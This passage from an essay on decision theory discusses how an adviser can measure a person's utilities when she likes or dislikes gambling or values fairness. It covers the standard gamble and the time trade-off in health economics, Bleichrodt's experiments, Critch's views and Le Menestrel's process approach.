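An adviser may need to ask a thrill-seeker two further questions. The first is what sure sum she finds as good as an even chance of £100. Suppose the gambler whose thrill grows with the stakes answers £62.50. If money has constant marginal value for her, then c = 0.5 in her formula. But someone who feels no thrill could give the same answer if each extra pound matters more to her than the last. The adviser can tell the two apart by asking the same question about a 10% chance of £100. Under the thrill formula, that chance is worth £14.50, whereas a person whose utility is a power of the sum won would value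 it at about £21.

### If fairness only breaks ties

A parent who wouldn't accept any risk for a fair toss has a k of zero. The adviser can calculate her expected utilities as usual and consider fairness only when two options are exactly equal.

In *VNM expected utility theory*, Critch argues that such ties will rarely matter. A person who can't tell which of two options better serves her important aims should usually keep thinking. It makes sense to choose by a lesser preference, such as colour, only when time runs out, as when two online auctions for socks are about to close.

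Ties are more common for the parent, because she regards the children as exactly equal. Every lottery that is certain to give one of them the car has the same expected utility. But she loses very little guidance, because one extra rule, that more equal chances are better, ranks all of these lotteries. The rule applies only when the tie is exact. If her son's having the car is worth 1 and her daughter's having it is worth 0.999, she should give it to him and never toss a coin. Nobody knows her own preferences that precisely, so she and the adviser may be unable to tell whether the rule applies.

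### What a standard gamble measures

An attitude to risk can also distort the utilities themselves. Health economists use standard gambles to value states of health on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). They ask someone to compare living for a certain number of years in poor health with a gamble that gives either full health for the same period or immediate death. The utility of the state is the chance of full health at which the person finds the two options equally good.

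The main alternative, the time trade-off, involves no risk. If someone finds ten years in a health state as good as seven years in full health, that state has a utility of 0.7.

Under expected utility theory, the standard gamble and the time trade-off should agree as long as each year of life adds the same utility. They can disagree if people dislike gambling in itself. Suppose a patient values her state of health at 0.7, where full health is 1 and death is 0, but takes 5% off the value of any gamble. She will accept a gamble with chance p of full health, and otherwise death, only if 0.95p is at least 0.7, so she names a chance of about 0.74. Anyone who reads 0.74 as the utility of her health overestimates it, because her dislike of gambling raised the figure.

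Standard gambles do usually give higher utilities than time trade-offs, as Bleichrodt (2002) reports in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*. But he explains the gap without any dislike of gambling:

- People often value later years less than earlier ones, which lowers the time trade-off.
- They tend to give large probabilities too little weight, so they demand a higher chance of full health in the standard gamble.
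- They mind losses more than they welcome gains, which raises both numbers.
- In a time trade-off they may concentrate on the number of years, because they have to answer in years, and this raises the result.

The gap can also go the other way. *A comparison of standard gamble, time trade-off, and adjusted time trade-off scores* reports that 199 patients with cardiovascular disease gave higher scores in the time trade-off than in the standard gamble. A dislike of gambling alone can't explain that result.

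### Measuring with gambles only

*The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* offers a remedy for people who use one utility function, u, for gambles and another, v, for sure things. The adviser first finds u by comparing gambles only with other gambles, so that any liking or dislike for gambling affects both sides. The adviser then finds v by comparing sure things with gambles, because the v of a sure thing equals the expected u of an equally good gamble.

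Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, tried both kinds of comparison on 65 economics students in Murcia. One of the health states involved moderate pain and anxiety and some problems with walking and self-care. In the standard gamble, students compared this state for certain with a gamble between full health and death. In another session, they compared a 35% chance of the state with a chance r of full health, with death otherwise in both cases. If the two gambles are equally good, the utility of the state is r/0.35. The median answers imply these utilities:

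| Years in the state | Sure thing against gamble | Gamble against gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 24 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 38 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

The difference is large enough to affect medical decisions. Health services often measure a treatment's benefit by multiplying the improvement in utility by the number of years it lasts. By this measure, restoring someone to full health for 24 years adds about 8 years of full health using the first set of numbers and about 12 using the second. *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities* (Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) also found substantially higher utilities from standard gambles, but suggested the reason may be that people find it harder to compare two gambles.

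Applying the remedy to the 24-year answers gives u = 0.49 and v = 0.68, so certainty adds 0.19 to the value of the state. But this assumes the two-function model is right, and the experiment only partly supports that model. Bleichrodt and colleagues used three methods that compare a sure thing with a gamble and two that compare gambles. As the model predicts, the first three gave higher utilities than the other two, which agreed with each other if each year of life counts equally. However, the first three disagreed among themselves, which the model can't explain.

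Prospect theory fitted the results best. After Bleichrodt and colleagues chose the best parameters for each theory, one to four of the ten comparisons between methods still showed a significant difference under prospect theory, compared with four to seven under the two-function model. Prospect theory had twice as many parameters to adjust, so some of this advantage is unsurprising.

The remedy also depends on certainty being special. If someone's dislike of risk changes smoothly with the odds, as in the thrill formula with c = −0.5, comparing only gambles doesn't cancel it out. For a health state worth 0.50 to her when it is certain, she would give 0.62 in a standard gamble and 0.56 in a comparison of gambles, so the comparison removes only about half of the error.

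### Does the loss count against the preference?

The remedy separates a patient's two utilities but doesn't establish which one her doctor should use. If she has to choose between two risky operations, her doctor needs only u. If she could also avoid surgery and live with her condition, the extra value of certainty might determine the choice, so her doctor needs to know whether to respect it.

Bleichrodt would correct for overweighted losses and distorted probabilities before making any recommendation. He regards both as biases because he thinks recommendations should follow a theory of how people ought to choose, and he sees no viable alternative to expected utility. This correction is easy to accept when a patient misjudges a probability, but harder when she understands the odds and hates the idea of gambling with her life.

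Critch discusses someone who prefers a 60% chance of human extinction by nuclear war and a 30% chance of extinction by asteroids to a 90% chance of extinction by nuclear war. She may think asteroids are less bad, but a reader pointed out that she might just prefer not to know which disaster is coming. An adviser could check by offering her a 90% chance of extinction by asteroids. If she prefers the mixture to that too, no fixed utilities fit her preferences. Critch says we can't model a preference for uncertainty in a way that lets us calculate utilities. He doesn't mind, because he thinks it would be "a normative step backward" to count people who prefer uncertainty in itself as rational.

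His criticism applies more directly to Ann and the gambler than to the parent. Critch himself thinks it is natural to say that a car won in a coin toss is slightly better than one simply given to you. The parent wants uncertainty only because it gives both children a chance.

Being hard to advise doesn't make someone irrational. Suppose a buyer wants a tow bar only on a car with a powerful engine, and has many other such preferences. Nine questions are no longer enough to find her utilities for the ten features, and in the worst case she has to answer all 1,022 questions. Expected utility theory allows her preferences, and nobody would tell her to simplify them for the adviser's convenience. Critch therefore needs some other reason to show that liking uncertainty is a mistake. If it led to a sure loss, that would be a reason, but as we saw, people can avoid the loss by sticking to their plans.

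However, advice that leaves out something a person values is bad advice, though how bad varies. An adviser who ignores fairness would tell the parent that picking a child is as good as tossing a coin. If she would accept at most a 1% risk of losing the car in order to toss the coin, picking a child on this advice is about as bad for her as that risk. Ann has more to lose, because with the utilities we gave her, being sent on the harmless climb is as bad as raising the risk of death on her favourite climb from 1% to about 8%.

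In *A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling*, Le Menestrel (2001) tries to respect such values while keeping some of the guidance. He calculates expected utility from the prizes alone and ranks processes, such as gambling and not gambling, separately. A person should choose an option if it is at least as good as the alternative on both rankings. Someone who makes the usual Allais choices then reveals a dislike of gambling, since she turns down a gamble with higher expected utility. If the sure $1 million were raised to $2 million, she would still have to choose it, so the theory makes testable predictions.

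The theory doesn't determine which option to choose when the two rankings disagree. If Ann finds two routes equally thrilling, it implies that she should choose one with a 5% risk over one with a 20% risk. But it doesn't determine whether she should choose the 5% route or a perfectly safe one, because it doesn't measure how much the thrill is worth. According to Le Menestrel, Harsanyi argued in 1993 that expected utility must exclude the value of a process for differences in utility to remain measurable, but he also saw the need for a theory that covers this value.

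Anyone who wants an adviser to respect a liking or dislike for risk has to show that it is a real, fairly stable value and follows a pattern the adviser can use. Farquhar describes an experiment by Amos Tversky that bears on whether such a value is stable. Many people preferred a sure $45 to an even chance of $100, but preferred a 5% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $45. No utility function fits both choices, since the second pair is the first with all the chances divided by ten. When Tversky let these people change their answers, most were mildly embarrassed, but very few wanted to.

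Their persistence makes a careless slip unlikely, but they might have been attached to a mistake. An adviser can find out more by asking for reasons. If a patient's answers give 0.68 by one method and 0.49 by the other, her doctor can show her both numbers. She may say she hadn't noticed the questions were related, and want to answer them again. Or she may say she can't bear to gamble with her life, which gives her doctor a reason to recommend the treatment that doesn't require a gamble.
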